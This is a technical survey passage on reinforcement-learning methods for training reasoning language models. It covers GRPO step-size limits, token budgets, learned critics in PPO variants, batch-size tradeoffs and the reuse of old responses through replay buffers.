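The threshold is sharp up to constants. Suk and Duan construct a problem where every step points in a helpful direction but is too long, so the success rate falls at each step until it reaches zero. The largest safe step is also inversely proportional to response length, which may be why dividing by response length stabilises GRPO. This division also causes the length bias described earlier, so removing the bias may require a smaller learning rate for long responses.

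In Suk and Duan's token-level theorem, the safe step for a fixed gradient gap and response length is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate. GRPO's step is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a success rate of 50%, both expressions equal 0.5. At 99%, the first is 0.01 and the second is about 0.1, so a learning rate that was just safe at 50% is now about ten times too large. Dr. GRPO's step is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and stays within the limit. Suk and Duan suggest that such overshooting explains why training often stagnates below 100%. This remains a hypothesis, because their proof of collapse doesn't involve the factor $1-p$.

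They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy followed $M$ along roughly the S-shaped curve the theory predicts. This is a weak test, since any sequence of sufficiently small steps changes the log-odds by about $\Delta\eta$. The theorem doesn't predict how large $\Delta$ will be or whether it will stay positive, so it can't predict whether a training run will succeed. It needs no assumption about coverage or realizability because $\Delta$ already includes the effects of problems with either.

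### Token budgets and sample sizes

The relative-budget theory of Wachi and colleagues predicts how many responses each round of training needs. Let $H$ be the token limit, let $T$ be the number of tokens the base model writes before it first reaches a correct solution, and let $\xi = H/\mathbb{E}[T]$ be the relative budget. A correct response earns a reward of $H - T + 1$.

If $\xi$ is well below 1, the model has only a small probability $q$ of finishing in time, and the number of responses needed to guarantee an improvement grows like $q^{-3/2}$, which is 1,000 when $q$ is 1%. Around $\xi = 1$, this number doesn't depend on $\xi$. For large $\xi$, the model nearly always succeeds, each round brings less improvement, and the number of responses needed grows at least in proportion to $\xi$. If $T$ follows a gamma distribution, $\xi$ grows linearly over the rounds, and the number of responses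 needed per round grows like $\xi^2$.

Wachi and colleagues measured the variance of a 3-billion-parameter model's reward on school mathematics at different token limits. There was almost no signal below $\xi = 0.8$, and the variance levelled off between about 1.5 and 1.8. They also trained models with GRPO at different limits, and accuracy after training rose sharply near $\xi = 1$ but gained little beyond 1.5. These models may also have done badly at low limits because they had no room to finish their answers during training.

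The guarantee covers an algorithm by Setlur and colleagues that learns a reward function and optimises the policy within a fixed distance of the base model. It doesn't cover GRPO or a single score of 1 or 0 at the end, a case that Wachi and colleagues leave open. The variance of such a score is $q(1-q)$, which peaks when half of the responses finish in time, which happens when the limit is the median of $T$. For the gamma distributions in Wachi and colleagues' model, the median is between about 0.7 and 1 times the average. This score would therefore give the strongest signal at a somewhat lower limit than they recommend.

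### Assumptions and promises

| Result | Main assumptions | Promise | Gap for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in a table | Repeated visits to every prefix and token; suitable step sizes | Convergence to the optimal values | Too many prefixes; can diverge with shared weights |
| Soft residual minimisation in a table (Lee and Yang) | Discount below 1; small enough steps | Geometric convergence to the soft optimum | With linear features, only a stationary point |
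| TBRM (Yuan and colleagues) | Deterministic transitions; realizability; coverage; nearly minimal loss | Nearly optimal penalised score from finite off-policy data | Empty at realistic sizes; coverage is over whole responses |
| Optimistic residual minimisation (Chen and colleagues) | Deterministic transitions; realizability; coverability | Nearly optimal score from data it collects itself | Needs far too many rounds; harder to optimise |
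| Softmax policy gradient in a table | Exact gradients; every state reachable | Convergence to the global optimum | Can take exponentially long |
| Gradient gap (Suk and Duan) | Some initial success; smooth policy; short steps that keep pointing the right way | Success rate approaches 100% | Can't tell in advance whether the steps will help |
| Relative budget (Wachi and colleagues) | Solvable problems; regular solution times; extra reward for early solutions | Number of responses needed for each improvement | Covers neither GRPO nor a single pass-or-fail score |

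## Does a learned critic improve credit assignment in policy-gradient training?

A learned critic helps most when each update uses few responses. With large enough batches, GRPO usually performs as well, because averaging over many responses removes the noise that a critic would otherwise reduce. Ordinary critics are poor at finding the decisive steps within a response, although several 2026 methods improve them.

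### How PPO turns values into advantages

PPO's critic, $V_\phi$, is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that predicts the expected score from a prefix. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and a target, often the final score of the response. The policy update uses the same clipped objective as GRPO, but each token has its own advantage.

PPO computes these advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the one-step residuals of the critic. Without discounting,

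$$\delta_t = r(s_t,a_t) + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t = \sum_{k \geq 0} \lambda^{k}\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in estimated value that it causes. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $r - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final score minus a baseline for the prefix.

For the response "A y" in the two-token problem, a perfect critic has residuals of +0.3 for A and −0.8 for y. PPO uses these residuals as the advantages at $\lambda = 0$, so it reinforces A even though the response failed. GRPO penalizes both tokens equally. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO also penalizes A, as OREO does, and A's advantage is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 0.375. Even a perfect critic therefore separates good tokens from bad ones in a single response only when the algorithm relies heavily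 on the critic's estimates.

Relying on a critic's value estimates is risky if they are wrong. The next table shows the estimated gradient for the log-odds of opening with A under three different critics. The true gradient is 0.15, and all three critics give the correct value of 0.5 at the start.

| Critic's values after A and after B | $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
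| 0.8 and 0.2 (exact) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (reversed) | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Any of these | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's errors bias the gradient, and sampling more responses doesn't remove this bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is right on average whatever the critic outputs, but it contains the noise from all later tokens. Values in between reduce this noise but add some of the critic's bias.

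### Why critics fell out of use

Most open reasoning projects dropped the critic after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) lists the reasons developers gave: GRPO needs less memory and is simpler to implement, and critics' value estimates were unreliable.

VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) replaced the critic's estimates with sampling. It samples several new continuations of an intermediate prefix from the current policy and uses their average score as the prefix's value. This estimate has no systematic error, so researchers also use it to test critics. However, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows with response length. For a 10,000-token response, eight continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes would take about 400,000 more tokens, or 40 times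 the original response.

Two methods from 2025 kept the critic and tried to fix it. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, describe the two faults that VC-PPO addresses. A new critic's value estimates are misleading at first, so VC-PPO trains the critic with the policy frozen before training both. The final score also has less effect on the targets for earlier tokens if the critic's own targets use a $\lambda$ below 1, as with DQO's λ-returns, so VC-PPO sets $\lambda$ to 1 for these targets.

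VAPO sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the response length $H$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the final score has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage. A larger $\alpha$ shifts weight from the critic to the final score.

Neither VC-PPO nor VAPO clearly beat GRPO when other teams reran them. Shan and colleagues measured an average of 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter model. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 37.6% for VAPO and 38.5% for GRPO with a model of the same size, and 32.0% and 35.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Both teams used the older methods as baselines for their own, so they had less reason to tune them.

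### Flat values where the reasoning turns

In the SPPO paper, Wang and colleagues plotted a PPO critic's estimates along correct and wrong responses to ten randomly chosen problems. The curves overlapped until the last few tokens. They call this the tail effect, and object that the advantage of a correct response vanishes near its end. This is appropriate once the outcome is settled, since the remaining tokens don't change it. The earlier overlap is more worrying, but it could also mean that the outcome was undecided until late in the response.

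Sampled continuations can distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and compared its critic's estimates with the success rates of at least 128 continuations from each of 19 points in a response. The success rates often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimates barely moved or moved the other way, which they call value flattening.

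The TPPO paper reports a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter model, using about 5.9 million continuations across two methods and five stages of training. The PPO critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success rose or fell between two points in 50.3% of cases at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model wrongly concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution to an equation. The continuations' success rate fell by 0.99 at that step, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. At $\lambda = 0$, such a critic would give about half of all steps an advantage with the wrong sign.

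Li and colleagues trace the flattening partly to the critic's loss. When every prefix of a response has the final score $r$ as its target, the average squared error over the response splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{mean}_t\bigl[(r - v_t)^2\bigr] = (r - m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t[v_t],$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's estimate at prefix $t$, $m$ is the average of these estimates, and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is their variance over the prefixes of the response. The last term penalises any variation within the response. For "A y", the exact values of 0.5 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.445, while a constant 0.65 has only 0.423.

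Over all four responses, the exact values still have a lower error than a constant 0.5 (0.205 compared with 0.25), so the penalty would do no harm with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic. In actual training, the same long prefix rarely appears twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones. Neighbouring prefixes make this harder because they differ by only one token and produce nearly the same gradient, so thousands of targets per response add little information.

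### One value per prompt

SPPO's critic estimates the chance of success only at the prompt, not at later points in the response, so every token gets the same advantage, $r - V_\phi(s_1)$. This estimate replaces GRPO's group mean, so SPPO needs one response per prompt where GRPO used eight. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, SPPO matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast. A critic with 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as one with 7 billion and reduced memory use by 12.8%.

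The critic doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose. Across 200 prompts, its estimates correlated at 0.64 with the measured success rates. They also varied too little, from around 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved to 0.8 for those it nearly always solved.

Ordinary PPO did badly in the same experiments, and at 1.5 billion parameters it did worse than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's token-level values. But at that size, their training scripts also give PPO's critic twice the learning rate of SPPO's, which may have contributed.

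### Training the critic at a few points

Li and colleagues propose SP3O (Sparse PPO) to counter value flattening. It applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. The critic's error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points, and the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics rose from 37.6% to 45.6%.

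Accuracy depended heavily on where the points were placed. Three random points per response gave 36.6%, slightly less than ordinary PPO, so a weaker variance penalty can't be the whole explanation. The end of the response seems especially important, since adding the 95% point raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and reduced a measure of repetitive text from 18.3 to 1.1.

These experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic served only as a baseline. Apart from side effects of clipping and normalisation, more accurate value estimates could therefore help only by reducing noise in the gradient estimate.

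### A critic that reasons before it answers

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics can't do enough computation. A critic may have to check a half-finished proof to estimate whether it will succeed, but a single pass through a network allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. They cite results from complexity theory that a transformer of fixed depth can't compute some value functions in one pass, whatever its width. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish that the values of ordinary mathematics problems are this hard to compute.

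Their experiment gives the argument some support. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the success rates of one frozen 8-billion-parameter model, with ten random seeds per size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds.

GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic) uses a language model as the critic. It assesses the partial solution in writing and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the algorithm divides by ten. The prompt also contains the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. GPT-5, with this prompt but no special training, had a mean squared error of 0.129. The 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051 after reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its estimate. On average, this reward is highest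 when $\hat v$ equals the true success rate.

Unlike ordinary critics, generative ones became more accurate as they got larger. They picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for a random choice. On problems similar to the training data, their squared error was 20% lower, and on the 2024 AIME it was 53% lower.

The effect on the policy was smaller. GenAC raised average accuracy to 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, but used about 2.1 times as much computation per step as PPO. Most of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks. GenAC also assigns one advantage to each segment of a response, whereas VC-PPO assigns one to each token.

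### Values as accumulated evidence

TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) keeps the single pass but changes what the critic outputs. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of success change with each token by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

In the two-token problem, 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones open with A. Opening with A therefore multiplies the odds of success by 4, from 1 to 4, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

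TPPO's critic produces one number per prefix, adds up these numbers along the response, and converts the running total to a probability. This design can represent any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1, but it changes how the critic learns, because each number affects the values of all later prefixes and so receives gradient from all of them. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

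Wang and colleagues trained critics for the same frozen policy. TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The difference grew to 4–7 percentage points when critic and policy trained together, but TPPO's critic was still far from reliable about single steps.

The policy improved much more than one would expect from these figures. Average accuracy on mathematics was 7.0 percentage points higher than with PPO for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. With one response per prompt, the larger model still gained 7.5 points. Using cross-entropy alone helped an ordinary PPO critic somewhat, while TPPO with a squared-error loss broke down early in training.

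### OPPO's recursion without a critic

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, apply the same Bayesian idea without training a critic. Their method starts with the group's success rate, slightly smoothed, as the value at the prompt. It then runs a language model over the response twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without, and computes for each token

$$b_t = \frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{answer})}{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{b_t\,V(s_t)}{b_t\,V(s_t) + 1 - V(s_t)}.$$

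The scoring model $\hat\pi$ can be the policy itself or a larger frozen model. A token that becomes more likely when the model is given the answer raises the estimated value. The change in value is the token's raw advantage.

This recursion is only approximate, even with a perfect scoring model, contrary to the paper's claim. Bayes' rule compares correct responses with wrong ones, but the denominator of $b_t$ covers all responses. For A in the two-token problem, a perfect scoring model would give $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ instead of 4, and OPPO would raise the value from 0.5 to 0.62 instead of 0.8. Multiplying the value by 1.6 would give exactly 0.8, but with an imperfect scoring model such products could exceed 1.

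OPPO also takes the sign of each advantage from GRPO and uses its own recursion only for the size, so A in "A y" is penalized again, though less than y. Without this step, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the reward collapsed after about 150 steps. This is probably because tokens resembling the known answer get credit even in faulty reasoning.

With the signs fixed, OPPO's gains were largest on long responses. On MATH-500, OPPO's accuracy was 62.8% and GRPO's was 52.0% for responses above 1,024 tokens, while for responses of up to 256 tokens the figures were 89.2% and 88.5%. Using a 32-billion-parameter scoring model raised the AIME result further, to 51.3%, but the policy then also benefits from a stronger model's knowledge.

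### How much did the new critics gain?

The next table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The sets of benchmarks differ slightly between papers.

| Method | Model | PPO | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| SPPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| SP3O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
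| SP3O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4 (VC-PPO) | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

Baseline scores vary as much as the methods' scores. The SP3O and TPPO experiments started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used nearly the same seven benchmarks, but plain PPO reached 48.5% in the SP3O experiments and 37.5% in the TPPO ones. TPPO itself reached 45.9%, which is lower than plain PPO in the SP3O experiments. The training data differed, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods, but an eight-point improvement over a weak baseline may be smaller over a stronger one.

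### Bias, noise and the size of the batch

Comparisons like these usually use a single batch size, but Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update, but computed advantages differently. PPO sampled one response per problem, while GRPO sampled up to 16.

Their explanation concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers largely ignore its length. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true policy gradient. It is 1 for an unbiased method. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

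$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches shrink the noise term, but they can't raise the cosine above $c$. Relying heavily on a critic lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. The numbers in the following table are made up but plausible.

| Responses per update | GRPO ($c = 1$, $\nu = 4{,}000$) | PPO, heavy reliance ($c = 0.9$, $\nu = 1{,}000$) | PPO, light reliance ($c = 0.98$, $\nu = 2{,}000$) |
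|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily reliant version at about 12,000 responses and the lightly reliant version at about 47,000, by which point the difference hardly matters.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and the running robot HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's median error on HalfCheetah was 0.003. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every stage measured after the start of training, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. They didn't measure either in this way for language models, where older responses and the optimiser weaken the link between the cosine and progress.

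### When GRPO catches up

The training results mostly follow this pattern. In the next table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at 256 responses per update and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led at 256 or any larger size tested, and the methods were tied at the largest. The three PPO columns use different values of VAPO's $\alpha$, and PPO relies most on the critic at 0.1.

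| Task | Steps per attempt | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads |
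| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
| Mathematics | Up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Up to 64 turns | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained using PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ averaged 43.0% with four responses per update, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. The scores were 47.3% and 46.5% with 256 responses, and 48.2% and 48.1% with 4,096. By then the critic no longer helped, but PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ relied on it only lightly and was not harmed. PPO at $\alpha = 0.1$ still trailed at 46.9%.

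The terminal agents were 4-billion-parameter models that carried out tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests scored the results. With 128 attempts per update, PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 33.8% on two benchmarks and GRPO scored 29.1%. With 512 attempts, PPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ scored 38.8% and GRPO 32.9%. With 2,048, all versions scored about 39%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the error estimates cover variation in the evaluation but not between training runs.

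### Longer tasks need larger batches

Longer responses make the gradient noisier. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a single score between 0 and 1, the noise scale of plain REINFORCE grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink.

When the horizon grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's measured noise scale grew 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032). The batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO that relied heavily on its critic grew far more in Pendulum, from 4 to 65,536, so the horizon also affects training in ways that the noise scale doesn't capture.

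At the same horizon, PPO compared more favourably with the critic-free method on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum. HalfCheetah has six controls to Pendulum's one, and its noise scale was 4 to 11 times as large. Similarly, the two methods tied at a larger batch size for terminal agents than for mathematics. Those two tasks differ in model, data and reward as well as horizon, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of horizon.

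### Counting the compute for agents

A critic takes additional computation, so runs with the same batch size can use different amounts of GPU time. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time each run needs for generation, for training the policy and any critic, and for copying the updated policy. PPO with 128 attempts per update took 91 GPU-hours and scored about as well as GRPO with 512, which took 342 GPU-hours. With 2,048 attempts, all versions tied, and GRPO took 18% to 29% less GPU time than PPO.

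These estimates leave out the critic's training before the main run. For the agents, that training took about 50 GPU-hours. A developer who trains only one agent would have to add this time, bringing PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still well below 342. The estimates also omit processor time on the machines where the agents run their commands. That time grows with the number of attempts, so including it would favour the smaller batch.

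PPO with 512 attempts per update scored 38.8% on the two benchmarks, about the same as GRPO with 2,048 attempts, which scored 38.9%. But on new tasks of the kind used in training, GRPO with its larger batch scored 70.8% and PPO scored 62.3%. A critic can therefore replace some sampling, but how much depends on the test.

### When learned values pay

In these experiments, the critic may have helped mainly by providing a baseline without repeated attempts at the same problem. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the version that relied lightly on the critic at every batch size. SPPO also did well with one value per prompt. Neither result requires the critic to identify the decisive step.

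Without groups, PPO can also spread its attempts over more tasks. In the smallest agent runs, PPO's 128 attempts came from 128 different tasks, while GRPO's came from eight tasks with 16 attempts each. GRPO learned nothing from a group when all its attempts scored the same. Wei and colleagues found that groups of 16 were close to the best size for GRPO in mathematics and the control tasks, but they didn't test group size for agents.

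A group mean is therefore usually enough for mathematics when responses are short and take little compute and batches are large. DAPO, for example, uses 512 responses per update, within the range where Wei and colleagues found GRPO catching up. A critic is more likely to help when each attempt is long and takes a lot of compute, as with agents. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the agent runs, so a method that learns more from each attempt saves GPU time where most of it is used.

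The critic in those runs saw the hidden tests and the target state of each task, information that the policy did not have and that may not always be available. In mathematics, the critic trained the policy about equally well with or without the reference solution, and results differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this test on agent tasks, where judging a half-finished task without knowing its goal state may be much harder.

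## Can old responses be reused, and does a value-based loss make that safer?

Value-based and policy-gradient methods can both learn from old responses, within limits. A value-based loss doesn't need the importance ratios that make policy gradients noisy on such data. In principle this is an advantage, but experiments have not yet compared the two approaches on equally old responses.

### Why old responses are worth using

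A model generates tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, so generation usually takes much longer than an update. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *ReFlow* that generation can take around 80% of total training time. In one ReVal experiment, Wang and colleagues measured 36.8 seconds for generation and 2.8 seconds for an update. At these speeds, a second update per round saves time overall if it cuts the number of rounds by more than about 7%.

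Developers also end up training on old responses without deliberately reusing them. GPUs that finish early can sit idle while others generate a few very long responses, and Tian and colleagues measured idle times of up to 60% of a training step. Many developers therefore use asynchronous training, which runs generation and updates in parallel, so the trainer receives responses from a policy that is several updates old. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that even with identical weights, the generation software and the training software can compute different probabilities for the same text.

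### Why a policy gradient goes wrong on old data

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model, but old responses occur in the wrong proportions. Suppose the model in the two-token problem has improved. It still opens with A half the time, but it now picks x with probability 0.9 after A and 0.95 after B. B is now the slightly better opening, and the true gradient for the log-odds of A is −0.0125. The original responses, with a baseline of 0.5, still give an estimate of +0.15. This estimate is the same however often the model already opens with A, so updates on these responses keep raising the log-odds of A indefinitely.

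Wrong responses cause a similar problem. In on-policy training, a token that becomes rare drops out of the samples, and the updates stop lowering its probability. In the stored data, "B y" always makes up 40% of the responses, so the updates keep lowering its probability without limit.

Weighting each response by its importance ratio corrects the proportions. "B x" is now 4.75 times as likely as before and "B y" only a sixteenth as likely, and the weighted average is −0.0125 again. However, a few responses with large weights can dominate this average. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

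$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. In this example, 100 old responses are worth about 36 new ones.

The effective sample size shrinks exponentially with response length because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the squared ratio of each token averages 1.001, the effective sample size is 37% of the actual sample size for responses of 1,000 tokens, 0.7% for 5,000 and 0.005% for 10,000.

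In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, the policy then moved sharply away from the one that had generated the data, and accuracy fell. This happened even though they capped each response's weight at 8, which had delayed collapse longest among the common remedies.

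### The same minimum, whoever wrote the data

A residual loss doesn't need the ratios. Under the optimal policy, every response to a prompt has the same penalised score, so the TBRM and ReVal losses are zero for each response separately, however often it appears in the data. Even if 97% of the data were "B y", only the optimal policy would have zero loss, as long as the other three responses appeared occasionally.

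If some responses never appear in the data, more than one model can minimize the loss. For example, if every response in the data opens with A, the loss can be zero whether the model opens with A 1% or 99% of the time, because the value at the prompt can change to compensate. Without realizability, some error remains, and the data determine where.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026), which shares two authors with the TBRM paper, studies updates on old data that multiply the gradient of a response's log-probability by a weight and by the score minus a baseline for the prompt. It proves that the optimal policy can be a stationary point of only two kinds of these updates. One uses importance ratios for whole responses, and the other uses a KL penalty with a baseline that equals the soft value at the optimum. Like TBRM, the second kind requires deterministic transitions.

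The KL route doesn't require a value function. Cao and colleagues show that an ordinary group-based policy gradient follows it if the KL penalty is part of the score:

$$\Bigl(r_i - \beta\rho(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bigl[r_j - \beta\rho(\tau_j)\bigr]\Bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

This update reduces the variance of the penalised score within each group and has the same optimal policy as TBRM when the value at the prompt can vary freely. Training therefore tolerates old data because of the penalty and the baseline, which a policy-gradient method can also use.

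The baseline changes the expected gradient on old responses, though not on new ones. Cao and colleagues show that lowering it by a constant adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the stored responses, which keeps it close to what the data cover. With this change, their guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy one wants to match, not of every policy the model could represent. ReVal may benefit from a similar effect, since its baseline starts at zero and its first updates only train the policy to imitate correct responses. On the original two-token data, such imitation would lead the policy to produce "A x" 80% of the time and "B x" 20% of the time, and both are correct.

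A correct minimum matters less when $\beta$ is so small that training stops far from it. At $\beta = 0.002$, a correct answer contributes 500, while the log-ratios in the example above are only between −2.8 and 1.6, so the update on old responses is almost the same as an uncorrected policy gradient.

### ReVal's replay buffer

In ReVal's main experiments, each round produces 1,024 new responses, eight for each of 128 prompts. The algorithm makes one update on these and another on 1,024 responses drawn at random from a buffer of the latest 5,120. A response stays in the buffer for five rounds and contributes to two updates on average. Responses are at most nine updates behind the current policy. This reuse is mild, since DAPO's 16 updates per round already create a lag of up to 15 updates.

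Wang and colleagues first tested heavier reuse by training on a single prompt at a time, with one, two, four or eight updates per round. GRPO made one update per round, always on new responses. The table shows the reduction in rounds needed to reach a score of 95.

| Initial success rate on the prompt | Speed-up over GRPO |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 40% | 4.1 times |
| 68% | 5.2 times |

On the hardest prompt, ReVal needed nine rounds and GRPO needed 33. This was the smallest relative speed-up on any prompt, although Wang and colleagues write that ReVal's advantage grows with difficulty. If the fastest run made eight updates per round, its nine rounds included 72 updates, more than twice as many as GRPO made. The experiment shows that additional updates can replace new responses, but not that those updates must be value-based, because GRPO wasn't tested with reuse. A model that trains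 on one prompt can also memorise the answer.

A more realistic test used many prompts with one response to each. ReVal reached its best accuracy after 470 rounds on average and GRPO after 580, which reduced the time by about 18%, from 7.5 to 6.2 hours. The reduction in time is harder to interpret than the reduction in rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to eight updates per round, and the seven additional updates, at 2.8 seconds each, should have made ReVal's rounds about 20 seconds longer, but the reported hours work out at about 47 seconds per round for both methods. GRPO was also at a disadvantage. In a group of one, the mean equals the score and every advantage is zero, so GRPO must have used a different baseline or none, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which.

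Even with replay, ReVal was still sensitive to $\beta$ and still needed a new reference model periodically. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reference model only every 400 steps, accuracy rose noticeably around the first replacement. But each replacement also changes the loss's minimum, so the argument for reusing old data applies only between replacements.

### Responses hundreds of updates old

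OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, works with much older data. It uses the squared loss of A\*-PO, but its reference model is the lagged copy that generates the responses. It estimates the soft value from groups of those responses and uses no importance ratios. When the copy receives new weights, the algorithm empties the buffer, so all stored responses come from the same policy. Ritter and colleagues note that one can read OAPL as value learning, with the log-ratio as an estimate of the optimal advantage.

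OAPL trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics while updating the copy that generated responses only every 50 steps. Over three runs, it was more accurate than GRPO with importance ratios, even though GRPO's responses were at most one step old. OAPL also remained stable when the copy was updated every 100 steps.

In a programming experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the lag reached about 400 updates. Training made one pass over a fixed set of responses, then four passes over new responses to 4,000 problems. The trained model matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000. Some of this reduction may have other causes. Ritter and colleagues left out problems that the original model never solved, and they reported the best of four checkpoints. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

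*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) describes an earlier method that also trains from a shared buffer. The method alternates between recent and high-reward responses, because using only high-reward ones can reduce variety.

### Replay in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods can reuse responses too. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second GRPO objective for stored responses, with its own clipped importance ratios. It computes advantages separately for old and new responses. Combining the two sets into one group to compute advantages reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics from 43.6% to 27.2%.

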